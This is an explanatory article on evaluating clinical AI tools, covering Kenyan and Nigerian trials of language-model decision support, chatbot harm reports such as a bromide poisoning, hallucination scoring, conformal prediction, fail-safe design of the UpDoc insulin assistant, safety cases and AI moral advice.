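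The tool achieved little on its own. In the first month, treatment errors were 4% lower, which could be due to chance, and clinicians left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues who could not see them. Penda then coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% among colleagues who could not see the alerts. A hospital that buys the software without this effort should not expect the same result. It should also plan for longer visits, because the median length rose from 13.0 to 16.4 minutes.

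Patients' outcomes did not clearly change. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit and reached fewer than four in ten. Of those reached, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether patients later seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of the care they received. Patients whom physicians judged to have received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

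Korom and colleagues found no safety report in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 random cases from the previous version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could assess. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a larger review published in March 2026, did find harmful advice. Its panel of physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 random cases would be about one in 3,000, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. The panel may have used a stricter standard than Penda's staff, or the tool and its use may have changed between the two sets of cases. In 118 other records, the review found that a risk in the clinician's first notes had been fully removed after the tool's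 feedback, so harmful and protective effects were about equally common.

### Randomised trials that followed patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a further trial at Penda, designed to measure patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Doctors who did not know the patient's group decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

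Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the controls. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, that is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one remains possible. It had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, but not a much smaller reduction.

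The records again improved, with reviewers more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's notes. But the trial separately measured the correct use of antibiotics and the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, and found no clear improvement in any of them.

The trial evidence is narrower than the word "safe" suggests, although Agweyu and colleagues' summary and the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* both use that word for the tool. During the trial, 27 patients went into hospital and six died, and reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. With no linked event among 4,693 patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of such events of about one in 1,560, assuming that the patients were independent and the reviewers missed nothing. Agweyu and colleagues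 warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. A panel that examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts considered 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions, and they decided not to extend the trial. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the general difficulty. Researchers can fairly easily trace a change in a clinician's notes to the model, but a change in mortality, which matters far more, has many other causes.

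A tool narrower than a language model has reduced deaths in a randomised trial. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports the trial of a system that reads heart tracings and warns the doctor when a hospital patient has a high risk of dying. Among the 15,965 patients, 3.6% of those in the alert group died within 90 days, against 4.3% of the others, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. This trial could detect a difference because deaths were much more common among its patients than in primary care. The system also had only one task, so the researchers knew which patients should benefit, and the reduction came mainly among those it had classed as high risk.

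Trials of language models for sicker patients are at an early stage. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, an emergency department pilot published in August 2026, found that doctors could use such a system safely, but they used it less and less over four weeks. The MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup plans to randomise 1,000 intensive care patients in *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*, with medical errors as the main measure. The trial is due to finish collecting its main results at the end of 2028, when the model it names, ChatGPT-5, will be very old. The model in the Kenyan trial, GPT-4o, was also no longer a leading one when the results appeared.

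### When the judge has seen the patient

The physicians in Korom and colleagues' study judged care by reading notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors who had met the patient would reach the same verdict. The study involved 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker saw each patient, wrote a plan and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician at the clinic then independently examined and treated the same patient before comparing the original and revised plans, which were labelled A and B at random. The health workers' plans did not affect patients' treatment.

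The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's comments, and after 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had seen the patients judged that 64% of the original plans contained an error, and they did not score the revised plans significantly better. The share of plans missing a medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but tests the physicians considered useless became more common.

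The research team offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The model's comments led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. The comments did not significantly increase the number of cases detected for any of the three.

Academic physicians also read the notes for 59 of the patients without meeting them. They found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had treated those 59 patients found a reduction of only about four points, which could be due to chance. The disagreement seems to come mostly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, but the treating physicians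 may have had good reason to doubt that a particular patient would benefit from more aggressive treatment.

The study shows that readers can find a document better after a model revises it, even when doctors who know the patient see hardly any improvement in the care. It does not settle which group was right. The revised plans were slightly less likely to be among the most harmful, though the evidence for this was weak.

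### What the harm reports establish

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health are not taking part in a trial. Evidence about harm to them comes mainly from individual reports, and the best known is a case of bromide poisoning that doctors in Seattle described in 2025 in Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases. A man of 60 came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he soon began to hallucinate. To remove chloride from his diet, he had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online for three months. His blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range.

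The blood test established the poisoning, and the man's account explains where the bromide came from. He also said that he had read, after consulting ChatGPT, that bromide could replace chloride. The doctors never saw that conversation. They put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT themselves, and its answer mentioned bromide without a specific health warning or a question about what the substitute was for. It is therefore plausible that the man received such an answer, but the doctors inferred it. He may have seen a remark about cleaning products and misapplied it. Nobody can know whether he would have tried the same experiment after an ordinary web search. (Lawsuits over medical advice can do better here, because a court can order a company to produce the conversation.)

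Incident databases collect many such accounts. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public one, relies largely on news coverage. An entry shows that someone publicly reported an event and linked it to an AI system, but seldom shows what the system wrote, what else the person had read, or whether the advice caused the injury. Reports of harm from emotional reliance on chatbots have the same gaps.

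The American patient-safety organisation ECRI put the misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026. In one of its tests, a chatbot approved placing an electrode used in electrical surgery over the patient's shoulder blade, which could have caused burns. The ranking is based on its experts' judgement of what hospitals should deal with first, and does not mean that chatbots injured more patients than any other technology did.

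### Why reports do not give a rate

The number of harm reports depends on how many people use a product, how often it harms them, and what share of those harms people report. Suppose a database receives 20 reports of serious harm from a chatbot in a year. If people had a billion health conversations with it and reported one harm in ten, there were 200 harms, or one in every five million conversations. If they had 100 million conversations and reported one harm in 1,000, there were 20,000 harms, or one in every 5,000 conversations. The 20 reports fit both cases, although the rate of harm is a thousand times higher in the second.

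A product with 20 reports may be safer than one with two if it has many more users. A rise in reports may reflect growing use or a famous case that prompted doctors to ask about chatbots. A case report can still show that a kind of harm is possible and help doctors know what to look for.

Success stories also lack a denominator. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Kenyan clinician would have sent a sick child home if AI Consult had not flagged a problem. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The story is good evidence that the tool can catch a dangerous mistake, but reporters don't hear about the visits in which it stayed green when it should have flagged an error. Korom and colleagues' data give some idea of how common those visits are. Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the tool's final rating of the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colours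 were therefore informative, but a green rating did not reliably mean that the treatment was free of errors.

Errors of omission are the least likely to be reported. The bromide left a trace in the man's blood, which led the doctors to ask what he had taken. But suppose the man with chest pain dies at home after a chatbot suggests a muscle strain and doesn't tell him to call an ambulance. His death certificate will record a heart attack. His family may not know he asked a chatbot, and if they find the conversation, they may see only a polite, sensible-sounding reply.

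Even trained staff with a reporting system record few errors. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the ten weeks of the 2025 study, while physicians who reviewed the notes found treatment errors in about half of all visits, though most of those errors probably did no lasting harm. Three of the 12 reports concerned problems, such as a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, for which the tool had failed to suggest a safer course. In Nigeria, health workers reported a mistake by the model in about three of 642 visits, but when they left the study, ten of 18 workers agreed that the model's comments had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that the workers reported so few because each report required a written explanation.

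### Where the clinics and the tests disagree

Every system in the NOHARM tests gave some advice with the potential for severe harm. Yet the supervisors in Brodeur and colleagues' study stopped no chats, and reviewers of the Kenyan trial attributed no serious event to the tool. These results are compatible because the NOHARM cases were hard enough to need a specialist, while most patients at Penda recovered regardless of what was in their notes. Clinicians also rejected some of the bad advice, and a model's failure to recommend a test may do no harm if someone else orders it. A low rate of observed harm in a clinic depends on its patients and staff as well as on the model, and it may not hold for sicker patients or for people without a clinician.

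The conflicting results on written judgements are harder to reconcile. Wu and colleagues found that doctors wrote better plans with AI, and the two Kenyan studies found better notes, but the markers in all these studies had only the text. Only the Nigerian study also asked doctors who had examined the patients, and in their assessments most of the benefit disappeared. That study was small, and its health workers had less training than Wu and colleagues' physicians, so it does not overturn the other results, but it is a reason to treat marks for written plans as provisional. Missing information explains only part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physicians had recorded, its comments improved, but not enough to bring the health workers' plans close to the physicians'.

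Clinicians in the clinics often ignored the model's advice, whereas the experiments on automation bias suggest that clinicians accept too much of it. In the 2024 Kenyan review, clinicians made no changes to 62% of the records. In the later trial, they fully followed only 19.5% of the red alerts that the panel examined, although the panel considered more than 90% of those alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. One reason may be that clinicians at work have a queue of patients and a long series of alerts, while a participant in an experiment has one case to think about.

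Clinicians who often ignore a tool's advice can still follow its bad advice. Of the 115 harmful recommendations in the 2024 review, 67 appeared in the final notes. In Nigeria, health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but they were only slightly more likely than chance to pick those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Both results fit the earlier finding that doctors let through most of a system's wrong answers. If a clinic tracks only how often its staff accept the tool's advice, as Penda did with its unresolved red alerts, it could raise that rate and let through more harmful advice.

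There is much less evidence about people who consult a general chatbot at home. None of the trials described here followed them to see whether they recovered. Bean and colleagues' participants were healthy people imagining an illness, and the harm reports include only cases that somebody noticed. A company could learn more by asking a random sample of users, with their consent, what they did after a health conversation and how they were a few weeks later. Such a survey would miss anyone who had died or was too ill to answer, unless researchers could also check medical records. But it would start from a known number of conversations, which harm reports cannot do.

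## Fail-safe design and the safety case

Clinicians miss many of a system's mistakes, and no practical test can rule out the rarest ones. Engineers who build dangerous machines have the same problem with components. They assume components will fail, and design the machine so that a failure does no serious harm.

A fail-safe machine has to detect a fault, have a safe state to go to, and reach that state before anyone gets hurt. A traditional railway signal does all this with very little equipment. A weak electric current runs through the rails of each section of track and holds up a relay, which keeps the signal green. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles short-circuit the current, the relay drops, and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a dead battery also cuts the current and turns the signal red, so nothing has to diagnose the fault. Red is a safe state because trains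 can stop and wait, and engineers place signals far enough ahead of a hazard for a train to brake.

In mid-air, an aircraft cannot safely shut down all the computers that move its control surfaces, because the pilots might lose control. The system therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working, perhaps with fewer functions, after a component fails. The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each containing three processors of different makes, so that the healthy ones can override a faulty one.

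Medical equipment often falls between these two cases. An insulin pump that stops cannot give an overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours. Stopping is therefore safe only for a while, and the pump's alarm has to bring help within that time.

### Why a wrong answer gives no warning

A chatbot has trouble with all three requirements, though timing is the easiest to fix. Many chatbots display a reply as the model writes it, so the man with chest pain may read "muscle strain" before any check of the whole reply has finished. A company can hold the reply back until the check is done, which adds a short delay.

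Detecting the fault is much harder. Engineers can easily detect a crashed server or a reply that breaks off halfway. But when a chatbot mistakes a heart attack for a strained muscle, the program has computed likely words just as it does for a correct answer, and the wrong answer reads equally well.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to how developers train and grade models. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing correct statements is in a sense harder than recognising them. The model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when used to judge a mixture of statements, half of them true and half false.

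Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by encountering them often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. The effects of a rare drug combination may be similar if only one case report describes them. Kalai and colleagues do not conclude that every system must invent facts, since a program with a fixed list of answers that replied "I don't know" to every other question would never do so.

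Developers then train the model further and compare it with others on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, a guess scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores none, so training for higher scores encourages guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

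They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a guess with a 50% chance of being right loses four points on average. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. (The paper gives two, but its own formula gives three.)

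Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in health, law, software and other fields, and penalises wrong answers. It reports a "hallucination rate" for each model, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. A model that always guesses would score close to 100%.

The rate differs widely between leading models. At maximum effort, it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was only 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79%, and had a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so Fable must have answered about 12% wrongly, more than half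 of the questions it did not get right.

These figures suggest that guessing depends heavily on developers' choices and that developers can reduce it. On an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. The figures don't measure medical errors, because the test consists of difficult factual questions rather than patients' messages. A low rate also doesn't make a model useful, because a model can achieve one by declining most questions. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belonged to a small model, LFM3-1.7B. But a developer choosing a model for a fail-safe product should require both accuracy and a tendency to say "I don't know" rather than guess.

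### What silence costs

Kalai and colleagues' scoring treats "I don't know" as neutral. In medicine, silence can do harm, as the adviser that recommended nothing did in the NOHARM tests. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs h, and silence costs s. Answering is then better than silence when

p > (h − s)/(1 + h)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and silence scores zero, the system should answer only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. If silence loses four points because the patient has nobody else to ask, the threshold falls to 50%. A developer cannot choose one threshold that suits every user, because one person with chest pain may be near a hospital and another a day's journey away.

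Handing the decision to a person is usually better than guessing or staying silent. A chatbot that cannot rule out a heart attack can advise the man to call an ambulance, which is its closest equivalent to a red signal. Stopping a train at a red signal does little harm, but sending too many people to hospital does harm of its own. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Innolitics, a consultancy, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the proposed tests would count false confidence as a safety failure, but also penalise needless refusals and sending everyone to an emergency department.

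Any rule about when to abstain needs a usable measure of confidence. In the tests on written cases, neither stated confidence nor repeated answers reliably separated dangerous mistakes from correct answers. Training may make this worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, but less closely after later training.

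### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee even when a model's confidence is unreliable. Instead of one answer, it produces a list that will contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases. Suppose that a hospital wants a list of possible diagnoses that includes the correct one 95% of the time:

1. The hospital collects past cases with known diagnoses that played no part in the model's training. For each case, it computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model gave the truth little chance.
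2. It sorts the scores from low to high. With n cases and a tolerated error rate α, it finds the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 cases and an error rate of 5%, this is the 950th score. It becomes the cut-off.
3. For a new patient, the software computes a score for every diagnosis in the same way, and lists all those at or below the cut-off.

The coverage guarantee is then

P(the correct diagnosis is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

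If the new patient comes from the same population as the old cases, the score for the new patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model will produce long lists.

The hospital can use the lists to decide when the software should abstain. If every diagnosis on a list calls for the same action, the software recommends that action. If the diagnoses call for different actions, as a heart attack and a strained muscle do, the software passes the patient to a doctor.

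However, the 95% is an average over all patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have typical symptoms and 100 have unusual ones. A method that covers 97% of the first group and only 77% of the second covers 873 + 77 = 950 patients, so it meets the guarantee but misses almost a quarter of those with unusual symptoms. The hospital can calibrate each group separately, but only if it knows which groups matter and has enough past cases from each. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the same coverage for every individual patient unless its lists are too long to be useful.

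Abstention creates a similar problem. For about 50 of every 1,000 patients, the list may lack the correct diagnosis. If the software makes a recommendation for 500 patients and refers the rest, all 50 failures could be among those 500, giving an error rate of 10%. A hospital therefore has to measure errors separately among the patients the software does not refer.

The guarantee also fails if new patients differ from the old ones, for example when the software is introduced in another country. Very strict targets again require many cases. For an error rate of one in 10,000, the hospital needs at least 9,999 past cases before the method can set a cut-off. Chatbots write free text, so there is no complete list of possible answers. Developers can split a reply into claims and delete those with low confidence scores, but deleting a doubtful warning may be more dangerous than leaving it in.

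### Why two checks may add little

Companies often try to detect errors by having a second model check the first. If each misses one severe error in 100 and their failures are independent, both miss the same error only once in 10,000. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

Two checkers that each miss 1% of errors will together miss one in 10,000 only if the errors that get past the first are no harder than usual for the second to catch. If the second misses 60% of those errors, the two together miss 0.6% of all errors, or about one in 167.

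Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on one million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.

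The students did not need to copy from one another for this to happen, since some inputs were harder than others. Suppose that 99% of dangerous errors are easy to spot, and each of two checkers misses only one in 1,000 of them. The other 1% are subtle, and each checker misses nine in ten. Each checker then misses about 1% of all errors. Even if the two work separately on every case, about 0.8% of all errors get past both, because 81% of the subtle ones do. The second checker therefore catches only about a fifth of the errors that the first one missed.

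Language models trained on much of the same text probably make errors on many of the same cases, as suggested by the radiology questions that three models all answered incorrectly. A different kind of check may add more than a second language model. A simple program that blocks any insulin dose above a limit cannot judge a patient's condition, but it is unaffected by how an answer is worded. It may also fail, for instance if a clinician enters the wrong limit, but its failures are largely unrelated to the language model's.

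### An assistant that talks but does not set the dose

Insulin dosing is one example of such a design. Many people with type 2 diabetes start insulin at a low dose, which a clinician raises step by step until their blood sugar reaches a target. Too little leaves blood sugar high, and too much can lower it enough to cause unconsciousness. A chatbot could talk to patients every day, which clinicians rarely have time to do, while a fixed protocol determines the dose.

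In a letter dated 23 December, FDA (2025) allowed UpDoc to market an assistant of this type, under file number K253281. Adults with type 2 diabetes use it on prescription. The clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjustments. Patients report their blood sugar, meals, doses and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. According to FDA's published summary, the product determines its instructions "based solely on a treatment protocol defined by the prescribing healthcare provider".

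That summary and FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describe a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service", but neither mentions a language model. The claim about language models comes from the company. In June 2026 it announced that FDA had cleared what it called the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* assumes that the announcement refers to K253281. It also examines UpDoc's patent, in which a language model collects the values and a clinical algorithm contains the dosing rules.

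Suppose a woman takes 20 units of long-acting insulin a day. Her clinician has set a target of 80 to 130 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood before breakfast, and the dose increases if her average is above the target. Her average is 118, so the dose should stay the same. If she mentions chest pain and the protocol does not list it, UpDoc locks and tells her to seek medical attention, without a language model having to decide whether she has a heart attack or a strained muscle. For symptoms that the protocol does list, UpDoc may reduce the dose or lock, depending on the clinician's instructions.

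This meets the fail-safe requirements well for faults that reach the protocol. When she reports a symptom, the software detects it, and the lock prevents the software from raising her dose. The lock does not treat her, so she still has to get help in time.

The conversation can fail in ways that the protocol cannot detect. If she says "one-eighteen" and the software records 180 on several mornings, her average appears above target. The number is plausible, so a check for impossible values would not catch it, and the protocol would correctly apply its rule to the wrong data. If she says she felt shaky yesterday but is fine now, and the language model leaves this out, the protocol receives no symptom and does not lock.

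By default, UpDoc limits each change to 20% of the dose, so the woman's 20 units could rise to no more than 24 in one step. But four such increases would more than double the dose, and a clinician can allow increases as often as every three days with some insulins. The maximum dose that the clinician enters is therefore an essential second limit, particularly if the same mistake happens repeatedly.

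UpDoc can receive readings directly from a glucose meter, which avoids misheard numbers. A designer could reduce the remaining risk by having the system ask fixed yes-or-no questions about symptoms, show the patient every recorded value for confirmation, and display the calculated dose without letting a language model reword it. The FDA's public documents do not show whether UpDoc does these things.

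### Turning the design into a safety case

A safety case sets out this reasoning so that others can examine it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes its three main elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The main claim usually rests on several smaller ones.

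For UpDoc, the main claim might be that the product is acceptably safe for adults with type 2 diabetes whose clinician has entered a suitable protocol. Four smaller claims would have to support it. The table builds them from FDA's public record and adds the counter-evidence for each:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model cannot choose the dose | The dose comes only from the clinician's protocol | FDA's description of the product; software specifications and tests | The model may give the protocol wrong data |
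| One wrong entry changes the dose only slightly | The software limits each change and the total dose | Default limit of 20%; maximum dose set by the clinician | Repeated errors add up, and the clinician can alter both limits |
| Symptoms prevent unsafe increases | Listed symptoms trigger the clinician's instructions, and others lock the system | FDA's description; software tests | The patient may not mention a symptom, or the software may not record it |
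| Patients get help in time | The software tells them what to do or whom to contact | Studies in which patients and clinicians performed the critical tasks | FDA reports no clinical testing, so there is no evidence of what sick patients did at home |

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an existing insulin calculator whose users enter data by keypad. The reviewers accepted detailed software documents and studies of whether people could use the product safely. The plan for later updates requires the company to keep the insulin calculation deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. This evidence supports the claim that the language model cannot choose the dose.

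UpDoc mainly adds conversation to d-Nav, and conversation is the part with the least public evidence. A Stanford trial published in December 2023 tested a voice assistant for insulin adjustment. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* reports that UpDoc's founders led the trial before they started the company. An assessor could use the trial as background, but would need an argument for why results from an earlier system apply to UpDoc.

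A direct test would be more convincing. The company could record conversations with a wide range of patients and have clinicians compare what each patient said with what the software stored. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent conversations with no missed symptoms or wrong numbers would put the rate of such failures below one in 1,000. The same number of conversations would be much weaker evidence of a general chatbot's medical judgement, because doctors would first have to agree on what it should have advised. UpDoc's design therefore makes the language model's task easier to test as well as less dangerous.

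This design works only because a clinician can write the rules in advance. Nobody has a protocol for everything people ask ChatGPT, and a product that locked whenever a question fell outside its rules would be of little use as a general chatbot. Innolitics reports that FDA's discussion paper places advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on its risk scale, even when the software only gives information. This is another reason not to treat UpDoc's clearance as evidence that a general-purpose model can adjust insulin without the protocol.

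### What the standards require

Engineers can draw on existing standards when they write a safety case. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, divides safety functions into four levels of integrity. At the highest level, a function that operates continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. The standard also recommends software methods for each level. Its 2010 edition mentions AI mainly as a way to correct faults, and advises against this use at every level except the lowest. The standard also calls for engineers to trace each safety requirement through the design to a test. They can do this for UpDoc's dosing rules, but not for the process inside a chatbot that produces its advice about chest pain.

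ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has a broader scope. As *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, a manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the risks, chooses and checks ways to control them, assesses the remaining risk, and keeps using information from production and patients afterwards. For a pump that delivers drugs, the hazards include wrong dose entries, misleading alarms and use under time pressure, as well as broken parts, and the same analysis should cover a misheard glucose reading.

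Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer has to decide what risk is acceptable and justify the decision. The standard sets no maximum failure rate and has no separate requirements for machine learning. A companion guide, AAMI TIR34971, explains how to apply it to machine learning, including hazards such as unrepresentative training data. IEC 62304, which UpDoc's maker used for its software tests, adds requirements for designing, checking and maintaining medical software.

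ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, gives guidance on AI in safety functions but sets no requirements. It classifies uses by how much the AI affects the safety function, from making its decisions to having no influence on it. It also classifies the technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it, engineers need additional methods, or no known methods are sufficient. A general-purpose model that set insulin doses by itself would probably fall into the last category. The report also discusses using simpler, conventional software to supervise an AI component, much as UpDoc's dose limits restrict the effects of a bad entry. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, separates requirements that engineers can comply with from guidance and examples.

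### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

Critics object that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. The writer's task is to show that a system is safe, and the writer's employer usually wants to sell or use it. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its operators had a recent safety case, which should have identified the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for about 30 years, and treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

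A company with a popular chatbot could easily make the same mistake. Millions of conversations without a known death may seem reassuring, but deaths linked to a chatbot can go unnoticed. A long safety case can also discourage scrutiny. Yu and colleagues cite one for an air traffic control system, with more than 500 pages and nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers may concentrate on the presentation because finding the argument takes so much work.

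Defenders of safety cases reply that writers and reviewers should seek defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. If testers find that UpDoc sometimes fails to record chest pain, they have rebutted the claim that symptoms prevent unsafe increases. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, if all the test patients spoke clearly in a quiet room, the results would be poor evidence about patients who slur their words because their blood sugar is low.

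This is a good reply if someone has both the freedom and the incentive to find defeaters. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave criticised the adviser for supporting the safety case without checking the work properly. A company could pay reviewers for each serious flaw they find. It could also record before testing which result would make it withdraw a claim, so that a failure would be harder to explain away. For UpDoc, it might decide that a single missed emergency symptom in 3,000 conversations would require a redesign.

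Language models can help with the search. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on using them in safety engineering, 14 of which concerned safety cases and their defeaters. When Yu and colleagues had four models review safety cases, the models found some real problems but also invented others and gave advice too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

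Other defeaters appear only after release. Gangopadhyay and colleagues describe how, after the maker of the surgical navigation system TruDi added AI-supported functions, users reported that it had indicated wrong positions and that patients had been injured. The reports did not identify AI as the cause. Such reports still weaken the claim that the updated system is safe, so a manufacturer need not wait for proof of the cause before reopening its safety case.

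## AI advice on ethical questions

Testers can count missed emergency symptoms because everyone agrees that missing one is a mistake. But if a woman asks a chatbot whether to let doctors take her father off a ventilator, two thoughtful people who know all the facts may disagree about the reply, and no later test will settle the disagreement.

There are three ways to use AI for such a decision. The daughter may want general moral advice, as she might from a friend or a priest. The hospital may want support for its ethics consultation service, in which a committee or specialist advises staff and families who cannot agree about a patient's care. Or the family and the doctors may want a prediction of what the father would have chosen. A prediction is easier to test than advice, because developers can compare predictions with the answers of people who can still say what they want.

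Developers have usually judged AI moral advice by comparing it with people's opinions. An early program called MedEthEx learned from a medical ethicist, who rated how strongly each option in a case engaged four duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* notes that the program needed one definite answer for every case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Even a perfect score would have shown only that it agreed with its trainer. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers on testing the moral abilities of language models. They argue that no answer key can be definitive because reasonable people hold too many different moral views, and that testers should check whether answers are reasonable and consistent.

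### How people rate the advice

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages about why an action was or was not wrong. The actions ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A university student had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4, a model from 2023, had written the other. Participants, who did not know that a machine was involved, rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair, virtuous and trustworthy, but not more compassionate.

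Participants showed a clear but modest preference for GPT-4, siding with it, on average, in about two more of the ten pairs than they did with the student. The students were taking an introductory philosophy course, and few of the actions were hard cases. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of participants correctly identified it in more than half the pairs, and many mentioned word choice and length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style.

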